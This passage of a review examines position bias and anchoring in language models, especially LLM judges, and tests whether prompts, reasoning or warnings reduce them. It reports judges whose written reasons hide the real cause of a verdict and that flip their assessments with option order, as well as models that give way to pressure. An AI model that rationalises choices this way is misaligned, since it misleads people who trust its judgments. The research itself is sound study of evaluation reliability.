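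PriDe, a correction devised by Chujie Zheng and colleagues, does not depend on which kind of preference is at work. It treats the model's probability for an option as the product of a preference for the slot and an assessment of the content. Suppose a model favours slot A over slot B by 4 to 1 when a certain answer is in A, and is evenly split when the same answer moves to B. The content counts towards A in the first case and towards B in the second, so multiplying the two odds cancels it out and leaves the square of the slot preference. The product is 4 × 1 = 4, so the model prefers slot A by 2 to 1, and PriDe divides out that preference.

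PriDe estimates the preference from a small sample of questions, so it relies on the preference being similar from one question to the next. The preference was moderately similar even across subjects, although accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the sample came from a very different subject.

The role of the labels is less clear in newer studies. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, tested 13 open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They replaced the option letters with identical dashes and asked the models for the full text of the answer. Together, these changes cut the variance in accuracy across positions of the correct answer to about a third of its original level.

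Dashes remove any preference for a letter, but some of that improvement probably comes from hiding a pattern in the prompt. The prompts included five solved examples, and in most tests the researchers moved the correct answers in the examples along with the one in the question. If the answer to every example is C, a model can copy the pattern. Nowak and colleagues demonstrated this with questions made of random words, on which some models scored above 95% with lettered options, when guessing would score 25%.

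Labels can also limit position bias. When Tang and colleagues had models write multiple-choice questions without lettering the options, the correct answers shifted towards the first position. They suggest that letters give a model cues for spreading the correct answers across positions.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, tested newer models with different labels on the answer options, using questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. The models saw the options without the question and had to guess. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with numbers. How often it chose the last option varied more, from 31% to 48%. Ovcharov concludes that the bias depends more on position than on the label.

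That conclusion is slightly too strong. A Cyrillic А and the number 1 are each the first label in their series, so a model that avoids any first label would behave the same way. Shuffling the labels would separate the two explanations, as it did in 2023. The distinction matters in practice because an instruction to disregard the order of the options does not address a preference for the letter C. Asking for the answer in full, without letters, might help with that preference. This also changes the prompt, but it does so by changing the task rather than by telling the model to be fair.

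### Instructions that name something to find

The debiasing instruction that failed to help GPT-3.5 on MMLU also failed on ARC, where the bias rose from 3.3 to 3.9 points. With chain-of-thought prompting, the bias was 3.4 points. The instruction correctly stated that the options were in random order, but it gave the model nothing to look for and no steps to take.

In *Attention Instruction*, Zhang, Meng and Collier (2024) gave five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a question and either three or nine documents, only one of which contained the answer. They added two sentences to the prompt that said where the answer was and told the model to use that part as its main reference. When these sentences gave the location as the "beginning", "midsection" or "tail" of the search results, they had almost no effect, even when the location was correct.

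In the other version, each document had a number, and the instruction named one, such as document 2. This time the models responded to the instruction. Llama-2-chat's accuracy rose by 4 to 10 points when the instruction named the document containing the answer. When the answer was in the first document and the instruction named a different one, accuracy fell by as much as 25 points. In another model, Mistral, internal measurements on ten examples showed increased attention to the named document.

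When Zhang and colleagues labelled the documents "beginning", "midsection" and "tail", instructions that used those words worked almost as well as instructions that used numbers, so the words themselves were not the problem. Attention can easily link a word in an instruction to the same word beside a document. Without such a label, a model has to work out how many documents there are and which lie in the middle before it can act on "midsection".

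An instruction about order has a better chance of working if it refers to something the model can locate. An instruction to ignore order does not, because it concerns the relation between all the items rather than any particular one. Numbering the documents solves only part of the problem, because the prompt writer still has to know where the answer is. The 25-point drop shows what happens when they are wrong. Such an instruction makes the model favor the position the writer chose instead of the one it would otherwise favor.

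Newer models may be better at working with relative positions. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studies how a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, lists a set of letters. The model goes from left to right by default but reverses direction when the prompt asks it to. The researchers traced this to 16 of the model's 1,152 attention heads, the units that compute attention within each layer. The model went back to left to right in 98.4% of new lists when they stopped these 16 heads from drawing on the instruction, and kept to right to left in 98.4% when they blocked all the other heads instead.

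In this case, an instruction reaches a mechanism that controls order. But "right to left" describes an action the model can carry out one letter at a time. An LLM judge told to disregard order has no similar action to perform, which may help explain why warnings to judges have had small and uncertain effects on position bias.

An instruction can also fail because the model gives it too little attention. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) presents a method that increases the share of a model's attention on a user-selected part of the prompt. The method improved instruction-following across a range of tasks and model sizes. It would be useful to test it on a sentence about random order. If the bias shrank, the sentence had been getting too little attention. If the bias stayed the same, the model probably could not act on the sentence.

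### Correcting a bias without removing its cause

A model might overcome a built-in bias without changing its source. People who know that two lines in an optical illusion are the same length still see one as longer, but they can measure the lines. Written reasoning could give a language model a similar way to check. Causal attention prevents the model from using the second answer while it processes the first, but each token of reasoning comes after both answers and can draw on both. The model could therefore restate the first answer's claims and check them against the second answer.

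Findings by Li and colleagues support this objection. Position gaps were smaller in recent large models, and smaller still in models that reason before answering. These models still process text from left to right, so a built-in tendency need not produce a large error in the final answer.

The effect of order also seems to depend on the model's confidence. In the 2023 study, PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had low confidence, and the new answer was usually one of the model's original top two. Ovcharov's test hid the question, which removed most of the information needed to choose an answer. Sonnet 4.6 then picked the correct option 12% of the time when it came first and 65% when it came last. GPT-5.6's accuracy varied by less than 9 percentage points across the four positions. But GPT-5.6 was also right about half the time without seeing the question, so it had more information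 to base its answers on, and its built-in reasoning cannot be switched off. The test does not show which of these differences made it more stable.

If order affects a model's answers because the model is uncertain, anything that makes it more certain of the right answer should reduce the bias, including reasoning that never mentions order. The same explanation would make a small gap on an easy test weak evidence that the preference has gone. Khan and colleagues cite a study by Tamba of four commercial models, in which position bias was detectable only when accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models made too few mistakes to reveal a preference.

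Reasoning helps most when it can settle the question, as calculation does in arithmetic. It often can't settle a rating of guilt or a choice between two good essays. If the reasons on both sides are nearly balanced, even a slight preference for one position in the order can decide the result.

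## Whether reasoning before answering removes order bias

A multiple-choice question might offer 92, 96, 102 and 112 as answers to 17 × 6. A model that has to reply immediately with a letter may have only a weak preference for 102, and a bias towards option A can outweigh it. If the model first writes out the multiplication, it reaches 102 before choosing a letter. It then only has to find the matching option, whose position should hardly matter.

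The idea that reasoning before answering removes order bias assumes that the reasoning produces the answer. The model might instead use the reasoning to justify an answer it already favoured. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, cites work by Turpin and colleagues in which models' answers came from cues that their explanations never mentioned. *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that LLM judges chose an answer more often when a label described it as new, but often left the label out of their written reasons. If position works like such a label, a judge that leans towards the first essay will justify its choice by citing that essay's merits.

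### The correct answer in every slot

Li and colleagues tested eight models, ranging from Qwen3-1.7B (1.7 billion parameters) to DeepSeek-V4 (1.6 trillion). They used about 14,000 questions from MMLU and asked each question four times, with the correct option in A, B, C and D in turn. The models answered either directly or after the sentence "Let's think step by step", and either with or without five solved examples in the prompt. Built-in thinking was off. The table gives the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between each model's best and worst positions for the correct option.

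| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Examples, direct answer | Examples with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 56.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 3.4 | 19.8 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 10.1 | 1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
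| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

Without examples, asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap in six of the eight models. It cut Qwen3-235B's gap from 12.1 points to 2.7 and DeepSeek-V4's from 8.1 to 1.5. But GPT-5.2's stayed at 3.6, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 1.6 to 3.4. The paper's introduction says that this prompt "consistently reduces position bias", which is too strong.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the rise in DeepSeek-V3.2. With 14,000 questions per slot, an unbiased model that is right 85% of the time would typically show a gap of at most about 0.6 points. By the same standard, the step-by-step prompt did not fully remove the bias from any of the eight models, since the smallest remaining gap was 1.5 points, in DeepSeek-V4. That gap is negligible for many purposes, so the prompt came close to solving the problem for DeepSeek-V4 in English.

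### Worked examples and other languages

Developers often put solved examples in a prompt to show the model what a good answer looks like. In this study, examples without reasoning made three models much more biased. Qwen3-1.7B's gap rose from 15.3 points to 56.9 because its score fell sharply when the correct answer moved from A to B. The gap for DeepSeek-V3.2, the least biased model without examples, rose from 1.6 to 10.1 points.

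Li and colleagues suggest that some letters may have been the correct answer more often than others in the examples. That would fit Nowak and colleagues' finding that models can copy a pattern in the answers to solved examples. However, Li and colleagues also write in their conclusion that spreading the correct answers evenly across the letters may make the bias worse, so the cause remains unclear.

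Examples that included written reasoning did much better, leaving gaps of 1.0 to 5.5 points in seven models. But GPT-5.2's gap rose to 8.1 points, more than twice its gap under any other prompt. The paper still describes the bias under this prompt as consistently low.

The researchers also gave the models translated questions with the step-by-step prompt. The gaps were often much larger than in English.

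| Model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.4 | 7.0 | 18.5 | 27.5 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.7 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.4 | 7.6 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
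| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.1 |

Part of the difference comes from sample size, because each of the other languages had only 1,425 questions. With that many questions, chance alone could produce a gap of about 2 points, so DeepSeek-V4 may be no more biased in Chinese than in English. Chance cannot explain GPT-5.2's gap of 20.8 points in Chinese or Qwen3-32B's gap of 29.5 points in Arabic.

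No single language was hard for every model. Qwen3-32B had a gap of less than 4 points in every language except Arabic, where Qwen3-235B had its smallest gap. A developer who checks a prompt in English therefore learns little about how it will work in another language. The paper gives no direct-answer results for these languages, so reasoning may still have reduced the gaps.

### Are thinking models nearly immune?

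According to Li and colleagues, thinking models are "nearly immune to position bias". They tested two models from the same company, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, with thinking switched on. V4's scores varied so little across positions without thinking that, as they acknowledge, there was little left to improve, so the claim rests mainly on V3.2. V3.2's scores varied less across positions with thinking on, but the paper shows this only in graphs and doesn't give numbers for the gaps that remained.

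With thinking on, the same two DeepSeek models also scored more evenly when the position of the document containing the answer varied. Each question came with 20 documents, and the one containing the answer was 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th. Across the eight models without thinking, the gap between the best and worst positions averaged 4.1 points, ranging from 2.2 for GPT-5.2 to 8.0 for Qwen3-1.7B. Each of the four languages had only 500 questions, so chance could produce gaps of two or three points.

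The researchers looked at 65 questions on which V3.2 did better with thinking. The ordinary version had failed to reconcile contradictory documents in 25 of them and overlooked the most relevant document in another 18. The researchers found no clear reason for the remaining 22. These cases suggest that reasoning helps by letting the model compare documents wherever they are in the prompt. But the model's greater accuracy in these cases doesn't necessarily mean it became less sensitive to order.

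In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight thinking models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, first with the options in their original order and then shuffled. No model's accuracy changed significantly. However, the six large models scored between 93% and 99%, which left little room for a gap between the two orders and limits what the study can show about order bias.

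Comparing overall accuracy before and after one shuffle of the answer options is also a weak test of order bias for any model. A model that favours one letter gains accuracy when correct answers move to that letter and loses it when they move away, and these changes largely cancel out if each letter is correct about equally often.

Ku's two small models, which scored about 60%, switched between right and wrong on 25% and 30% of questions, about equally in both directions. Ku attributes this to randomness, which probably explains much of it, because when Ku asked these models the same question five times, they gave the same answer every time on fewer than half of the questions. Position bias could also produce equal switching in both directions.

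Ku's stronger evidence is that the models chose the five letters about equally often, which makes a strong preference for one letter unlikely. Ku did not repeat the shuffle with thinking off, so the study doesn't show that thinking made the large models stable.

### Thinking models as judges

Tests in which models compare two answers leave more room for bias. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) compared two thinking models with three ordinary ones. One pairing was DeepSeek-R1, a thinking model, and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same family. The models chose between pairs of answers from four preference datasets. The table shows the models' accuracy when the preferred answer came first and when it came second.

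| Dataset | DeepSeek-V3, first / second | DeepSeek-R1, first / second |
|---|---|---|
| Emerton-DPO | .39 / .93 | .60 / .85 |
| Orca-DPO | .59 / .91 | .71 / .82 |
| Py-DPO | .61 / .93 | .76 / .79 |
| Truthy-DPO | .59 / .79 | .73 / .78 |

R1, which reasons before answering, still showed order bias. It did better on all four datasets when the preferred answer came second, by 25 points on Emerton-DPO. But it was less biased than V3, which had a much larger gap on every dataset, from 20 to 54 points.

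Wang, Lou and colleagues emphasise that thinking models favour later answers, and suggest that the models learn this from training texts in which long reasoning leads up to a conclusion. But V3 had the strongest lean of all and does not think before answering, which makes it doubtful that thinking itself is responsible. The researchers acknowledge that the cause may lie in training data that the DeepSeek models share. The other thinking model, a version of Llama 3.3 trained on R1's reasoning, also leaned towards the second answer on three of the four datasets. On Emerton-DPO, it favoured the second answer by 11 points, while ordinary Llama 3.3 favoured the first by 25.

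To test their explanation, the researchers inserted the words "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two answers. The DeepSeek models then favoured the second answer more. The added words contain no information about either answer, so the judges were responding to text that merely looked like deliberation.

*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) found a related bias in Qwen3-8B. When the model changed its answer while reasoning, the researchers asked it to choose between its earlier and final answers. It chose the final one more than 95% of the time, even when the earlier one was right. The researchers balanced the order of the two answers and hid which was which, so position cannot explain the choice. Longer reasoning can therefore lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one and keep the wrong one even when offered both.

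On factual questions, R1 was much less sensitive to position than V3. In a chemistry test with ten options, V3 scored 57% when the correct answer came first and 37% when it came last, while R1 scored 92% and 91%. R1's high accuracy again limits the possible size of its gap, but V3's errors clearly depended on position, and R1 avoided most of them.

### Adding instructions, examples or self-reflection

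Wang, Lou and colleagues also tried three additions to the system prompt. In a targeted prompt, they warned the judge about four biases. To counter position bias, they told it to pay equal attention to all options and to "shuffle the order mentally if needed". In a self-reflection prompt, they asked the judge to check its own reasoning for bias, without naming specific biases. The third addition was five solved examples of unbiased judging. The table gives the average accuracy across all five models.

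| Added to the system prompt | Truthy-DPO, preferred answer first / second | Chemistry, correct option first / last |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | .70 / .74 | .50 / .42 |
| Targeted prompt | .68 / .74 | .52 / .43 |
| Self-reflection | .69 / .78 | .52 / .42 |
| Solved examples | .65 / .69 | .45 / .41 |

The paper's abstract reports that targeted prompts reduce judging biases by up to 19%, a figure that comes from bandwagon bias. For position bias, the targeted prompt changed average accuracy by at most 2 points in any slot. Self-reflection widened the accuracy gap between slots on Truthy-DPO from 4 points to 9. The examples lowered accuracy in every slot, although the paper's text reports a 6% gain when the preferred answer came first.

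Averages can hide changes in models that lean in opposite directions, so R1's individual results are also useful. On Truthy-DPO, its accuracy was .74 with the preferred answer first and .78 with it second. The targeted prompt changed these to .75 and .76, self-reflection to .72 and .80, and the examples to .62 and .78. The content of the examples may partly explain the drop to .62. The published example for position bias includes advice that the first option is most likely to be correct, then explains why this advice is wrong, which could bias a model against the first option.

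The paper reports V3's baseline accuracy on Truthy-DPO with the preferred answer first as .59 in the main results but .69 in the results for these prompts. If .59 is right, the targeted prompt raised accuracy by 13 points instead of 3, which would be a substantial reduction in V3's bias. Truthy-DPO was also an odd choice for testing remedies for position bias, because the models were much more biased on Emerton-DPO.

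### Newer judges on harder comparisons

R1 dates from early 2025, and later thinking models are much more capable. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 recent models on 1,858 pairs of experiment designs. One design in each pair came from a published machine learning paper, and the other was a copy with a serious flaw, introduced by changing about 2% of the text. The models saw each pair in both orders and chose the sounder design.

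Reasoning before answering does not make a judge immune to order bias. The strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, chose the sound design in both orders on about 78% of pairs. Their accuracy on single comparisons was 86% to 88%, which implies that they were right in only one order on roughly one pair in six. GPT-5.5 was right in only one order on 261 pairs and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 258, or 14% each. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in only one order on 871 pairs, or 47%. These rates are higher than they would be on ordinary pairs, because the researchers had removed pairs that a panel of models solved in both orders.

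When a judge was right in only one order, it was usually the order with the sound design first. Ebadian and colleagues had another model read the reasoning behind the correct choices to check whether the judges had simply picked the first design and made up a reason. In 92% of Opus 4.6's cases, the reasoning identified the planted flaw and explained correctly why it mattered. So the model could find the flaw, but its final judgment still depended on which design it had read first.

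In one example, the judge compared a sound design with a flawed one that left certain failures out when calculating how often a method won. The judge called this omission a red flag when the sound design came first, but praised it for isolating the effect under study when the flawed design came first. Each explanation sounds reasonable by itself, so someone who read only one could not notice the bias.

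Among pairs that they judged correctly both times, several models also wrote longer reasoning and reported less confidence when the sound design came second. It is therefore risky to compare answers with long and short reasoning and attribute the difference to the reasoning's length. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a similar problem in research on how models' values affect their estimates. Longer reasoning went with less bias, but models also reasoned longer when their first estimate fell on the side they disliked, which could explain the link even if the extra reasoning didn't help.

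A better test is to vary the amount of reasoning and keep the questions the same. Ebadian and colleagues did this with 1,000 pairs. Every model they tested chose the sound design in both orders more often at higher effort settings, although the gains tapered off. This measure rises both when a judge becomes more accurate and when it becomes more consistent, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from reduced order bias. The choice of model mattered more than the amount of reasoning. Opus 5 at its lowest setting did at least as well as most of the other models at their highest.

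### Questions that reasoning can settle

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, judge pairs of answers in both orders, with thinking switched on and then off. The table gives its swap consistency by question type.

| Type of question | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| Difficult chat | 72.8% | 80.0% |
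| Safety | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| Reasoning | 76.4% | 96.4% |

Thinking removed about 85% of the contradictory verdicts on reasoning questions, which include mathematics and programming, but about 27% on difficult chat questions, where the better answer may differ only in subtle ways. With the same model and prompt, thinking helped far more when the model could check the answers by working through them.

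Even when a comparison has a correct answer, reasoning may not easily settle it. Each pair in *Tampered ML* had a correct answer, but judges had to decide how much a flaw mattered. On a set of 896 hard pairs, telling Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro that one design contained a flaw made them correct in both orders more often, and naming the type of flaw helped further. Only a user who already knows what to look for can supply this information, as with instructions that name the right document.

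Reasoning may even increase order bias when the choice is a matter of preference. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), models chose between two investments with different expected returns and risks. Four small models made the choices both directly and after explaining their reasoning. The published estimates can be used to calculate the odds that each model would pick the first of two investments it valued equally. With reasoning, these odds rose from about 1.2:1 to 14:1 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 2:1 to more than 8:1 for Gemma 2 9B, and from 1.5:1 to 4.6:1 for Ministral 3 8B.

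With reasoning, Qwen3-8B went from slightly favouring the first investment to favouring the second by odds of 3 to 1. That reversal is less certain, because which position it favoured without reasoning depended on the investments the researchers used.

Reasoning also made the models respond more strongly to the investments themselves, which could make a positional lean look larger than it was. Dividing each lean by the strength of that response corrects for this, and the corrected lean still grew in all four models, by a factor of 1.6 to 3.2.

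Buchanan and Foster also measured how often position decided the choice when seven models answered without reasoning. It never did when one investment offered both a higher return and lower risk. It decided 14% of choices when the higher return came with higher risk, and 42% when the model valued the two investments about equally.

Kraishan found no benefit from reasoning in a study of 30 business decisions. The study tested biases such as framing, where the choice changes depending on whether the same facts are worded as gains or losses, but it did not test order bias. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reasoning models were 0.03 more biased than comparable models without reasoning, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.07. The typical bias was about 0.26, so even the low end of that interval would be a reduction of only about 4%. However, some of the models reasoned only briefly. GPT-5.1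 used fewer than 120 tokens on average, whatever limit the researchers set.

A guilt rating involves both kinds of question. Reasoning can help a model notice that a laboratory result contradicts an earlier field test, wherever the two appear in the case. But the model cannot calculate whether the remaining doubt warrants a 4 or a 5, and the order of the evidence may still affect that choice.

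## Whether a prompt can cancel the effect of an earlier judgment

When a model rates a case twice, its input for the second rating usually includes the first. To prevent evaluation bias, a developer can tell the model to disregard the first rating or remove that rating from the input.

### How an earlier judgment stays in the input

A language model has no record of a conversation other than its text. With each new message, the software sends the model the whole conversation again, including the model's own replies. In a staged review, the first score is therefore part of the input for the second.

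In a revision loop, one model writes a draft, a judge scores it, and drafts below a pass mark go back for revision. Even if the judge starts a new conversation for each draft, the software may still give it the attempt number and the previous score. A system can also give the judge a label from a cheaper model that checked the material first. Self-debiasing deliberately shows the judge its earlier choice before it decides again.

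Earlier scores can affect later ones within a single output. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-3.5 score several qualities of a summary one after another. Its coherence scores agreed less with expert ratings when coherence came later in the list.

The idea that such scores act as anchors comes from studies of estimation. In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) asked GPT models to forecast quantities such as the temperature in Ottawa, after showing them a supposed expert's prediction of either 60°F or 76°F. GPT-4o's average forecast was 15.3 degrees higher with the higher prediction, and the gap was 15.6 degrees when the prompt told it to ignore the expert. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) found anchoring on 22% to 61%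 of questions, depending on the model. They tried asking two of the models to think carefully, which did not reduce anchoring in either.

### Making a judgment, seeing a score and answering twice

An interim rating could change the final one because the model treats the rating as its own and stays consistent with it. The model might instead respond to any score in its input, whoever gave it. Or the second request itself might change the answer, for instance because the model treats it as a sign that the first answer was wrong.

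Judging may leave a trace in a person's memory that nobody can remove, but an earlier judgment affects a language model through the text of the conversation, so a researcher can separate the three causes by editing that text. The final guilt ratings below are invented.

| Condition | Final rating | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| No interim question | 4.0 | |
| Interim question, answer replaced by a placeholder | 4.3 | +0.3 from answering twice |
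| Interim question, a score of 7 attributed to another judge | 4.4 | +0.1 from seeing a score |
| Interim question, the same score presented as the model's own | 5.0 | +0.6 from having made the judgment |

A researcher who ran only the first and last conditions would find an effect of 1.0 without knowing its cause. The effect of GPT-4o's interim guilt ratings is similarly unexplained. Anchoring alone is unlikely to explain it, because the final rating rose even when the interim rating followed exonerating evidence and was presumably low. A further control would change the score from 7 to 2. If the final rating falls, the model is responding to the score's value as well as its presence.

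Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used a similar design in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then asked again, either showing the model's first answer or replacing it with "xx". In most conditions, they also added the opinion of a fictitious second model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. It never changed its answer when the prompt showed its first answer and no other opinion.

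When the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model, the difference nearly disappeared (31.3% hidden, 33.2% visible). On this task, the difference therefore came from presenting the answer as Gemma's own. Answering twice had almost no overall effect, since Gemma's average confidence in its first choice hardly changed when the answer was hidden and it received no advice.

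Newer models also stick to answers they can see. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on moral questions, using a baseline that Kumaran and colleagues did not have. Suppose a model gives one verdict in 80% of independent attempts and the opposite in 20%. If it gave the rarer verdict first and then answered again without seeing it, it would switch 80% of the time. If it switches less often when the first verdict is visible, the difference measures the effect of seeing that verdict.

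To measure this effect, Huang and Zhang inserted the rarer verdict into the conversation as the model's own reply. On average, the models switched about half as often as the baseline predicted, and about 40% as often when the verdict included a written rationale. An interim judgment with reasons may therefore be harder to undo than a bare score.

The wording of the second request can also affect the answer. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges which offer no new answer, such as "Are you sure?", make models abandon correct answers but don't lead them to fix wrong ones. Simply asking again doesn't fix wrong answers either. A control for the effect of answering twice should therefore use a neutral request, because a challenge would measure the effect of expressing doubt.

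### Eight judges and a low prior score

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test with LLM judges, in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*. They wrote 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. They told GPT-5.2 to write one competent but not exceptional answer to each. Eight other models then scored the same answers from 0 to 5, with 4.0 as the pass mark.

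Each judge worked under three conditions. In the first, it saw only the task, the answer and the scoring criteria. In the second, it also saw a notice that the answer was a revision. In the third, it also saw an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score. The prior score was a random number from 0 to 3.99, always below the pass mark, because a real loop would not send back an answer that had passed. The judges did not know that the score was random.

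The experiment made 100 calls for each combination of judge, task, condition and temperature, with four temperature settings. Of the 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 gave a usable score. The table compares the condition that included a prior score with the one that had no metadata.

| Judge | Change in score (95% interval) | Change in pass rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 (−1.139 to −0.245) | −22.3 |
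| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 (−0.457 to −0.361) | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 (−0.326 to −0.221) | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 (−0.298 to −0.208) | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 (−0.324 to −0.150) | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 (−0.130 to −0.001) | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 (−0.050 to −0.001) | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 (−0.054 to 0.038) | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw the metadata. For two of them, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.3, the drop was small and the interval only just excluded zero. DeepSeek-R1 showed the effect despite its built-in reasoning. Larger models in the Llama family were not consistently less affected, and the 8-billion-parameter model was the least affected.

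The large number of calls makes each average precise, but the intervals mostly reflect how much the effect varied among the 20 texts, which is why Claude's is so wide. The average drop was about 0.3 points in creative writing, factual questions and summarisation, but only 0.05 in code review.

A judge that believes an earlier evaluator gave a text 2.0 has some reason to look harder for faults, so a lower score is not obviously irrational. But the system treats each round as an independent opinion, and an answer that failed once would be more likely to fail again, whatever its quality.

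GPT-4.1's ratings also make it doubtful that the model weighed the prior score as evidence. On a creative writing task chosen for its strong effect, the average score was 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 with the revision notice alone and 4.36 with a prior score. With a prior score, the first digit of GPT-4.1's rating was almost always 4, whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. A careful evaluator would treat 1.0 as much stronger evidence of a bad text than 3.9, but on this task GPT-4.1 responded mainly to the presence of a prior score.

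Kapetanovic and colleagues note that they cannot attribute the extra drop to the score alone, because the last condition also added the attempt number. Separating the two effects would require a condition with the same layout and an irrelevant number in place of the score.

### What the warning changed

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two remedies on one summarisation task, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The first was a chain-of-thought prompt with instructions to analyse each criterion separately, with evidence, before scoring. The second was a warning to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata, stating that the metadata "MUST NOT influence your judgment". For each prompt, they made 100 calls without metadata and 100 at each of four prior scores (1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9).

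The last two columns of the table are estimates, calculated from the average and the slope that the paper reports for each prompt.

| Prompt | No metadata | With prior score, average | Shift | With a prior score of 1.0 | With a prior score of 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 3.42 | 4.20 |
| Chain-of-thought | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 3.08 | 4.55 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | 4.05 | 4.03 |

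Under the plain prompt, GPT-4.1 scored the summary on this task about 0.8 points higher when the prior score was 3.9 than when it was 1.0. With the warning, that difference disappeared. Anyone who tested the warning only by varying the prior score would have concluded that it worked perfectly.

Even with the warning, GPT-4.1 scored the summary 0.457 points lower with the metadata than without it. The warning made the size of the prior score irrelevant but left the total shift in place. A test that only varies the prior score can't detect this shift, because it has no calls without metadata for comparison.

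The warning made the judge more lenient in general but did not shrink the gap caused by the metadata. It raised the average score with metadata from 3.817 to 4.043, and the score without metadata by slightly more, from 4.245 to 4.500. Comparing 4.043 with the original 4.245 is also misleading, because it makes the warning appear to have removed more than half of the metadata's effect. The added leniency would matter in practice, since it moved the summary's average score from below the pass mark to above it.

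The shifts under the plain prompt and the warning differed by only 0.03, about 1.4 standard errors, so the warning probably had no effect. Chain-of-thought increased the shift by 0.20, about five standard errors, and nearly doubled the judge's sensitivity to the value of the prior score. The written analysis may have given GPT-4.1 more opportunity to look for faults that would justify a low score, but the experiment did not test this.

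These standard errors come from repeated calls on a single summary, so they don't show how the prompts would perform on another text. The researchers also did not test the warning with only the revision notice, so the remaining shift could come from the notice, the attempt number or the presence of any score.

Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, found a related problem when they told models not to give in to pressure. The models estimated probabilities from 0 to 100 in 12 scenarios where, for example, a manager pushed for one conclusion without offering evidence. For Gemma 3 12B, the instruction reduced the average movement towards the requested conclusion by 9.0 points but increased the average size of the movement in either direction by 6.7 points. Some of Gemma's answers had started to move away from the requested conclusion, which lowered the first average and so looked like greater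 resistance.

### Wrong labels in a compliance check

The same warning was much more effective at Infobip, the messaging company where Kapetanovic and colleagues work. Its software checks customers' messages against the rules and labels each one compliant, drifting or prohibited. The researchers took 441 messages with human labels, of which an older classifier had labelled 219 correctly and 222 incorrectly. GPT-4.1 then labelled them all, with or without an earlier label in its input.

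For the 219 messages that the classifier had labeled correctly, the researchers invented a wrong earlier label. Under the plain prompt, this cut GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.26% to 68.49%, a loss of 7.76 points. With chain-of-thought, the loss was 5.48 points, which is not clearly different from the loss under the plain prompt. With the warning, accuracy was 74.43% with or without the wrong label.

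The 95% interval for that last figure runs from −5.02 to 4.58 points, so the data are consistent with no effect and also with a loss two-thirds as large as the one under the plain prompt. The improvement over the plain prompt is more certain, with an interval from 1.83 to 13.70 points. The zero also reflects gains and losses that cancelled out. Seven messages that the warned judge had labelled correctly switched to the invented wrong label, so at least seven others must have become correct.

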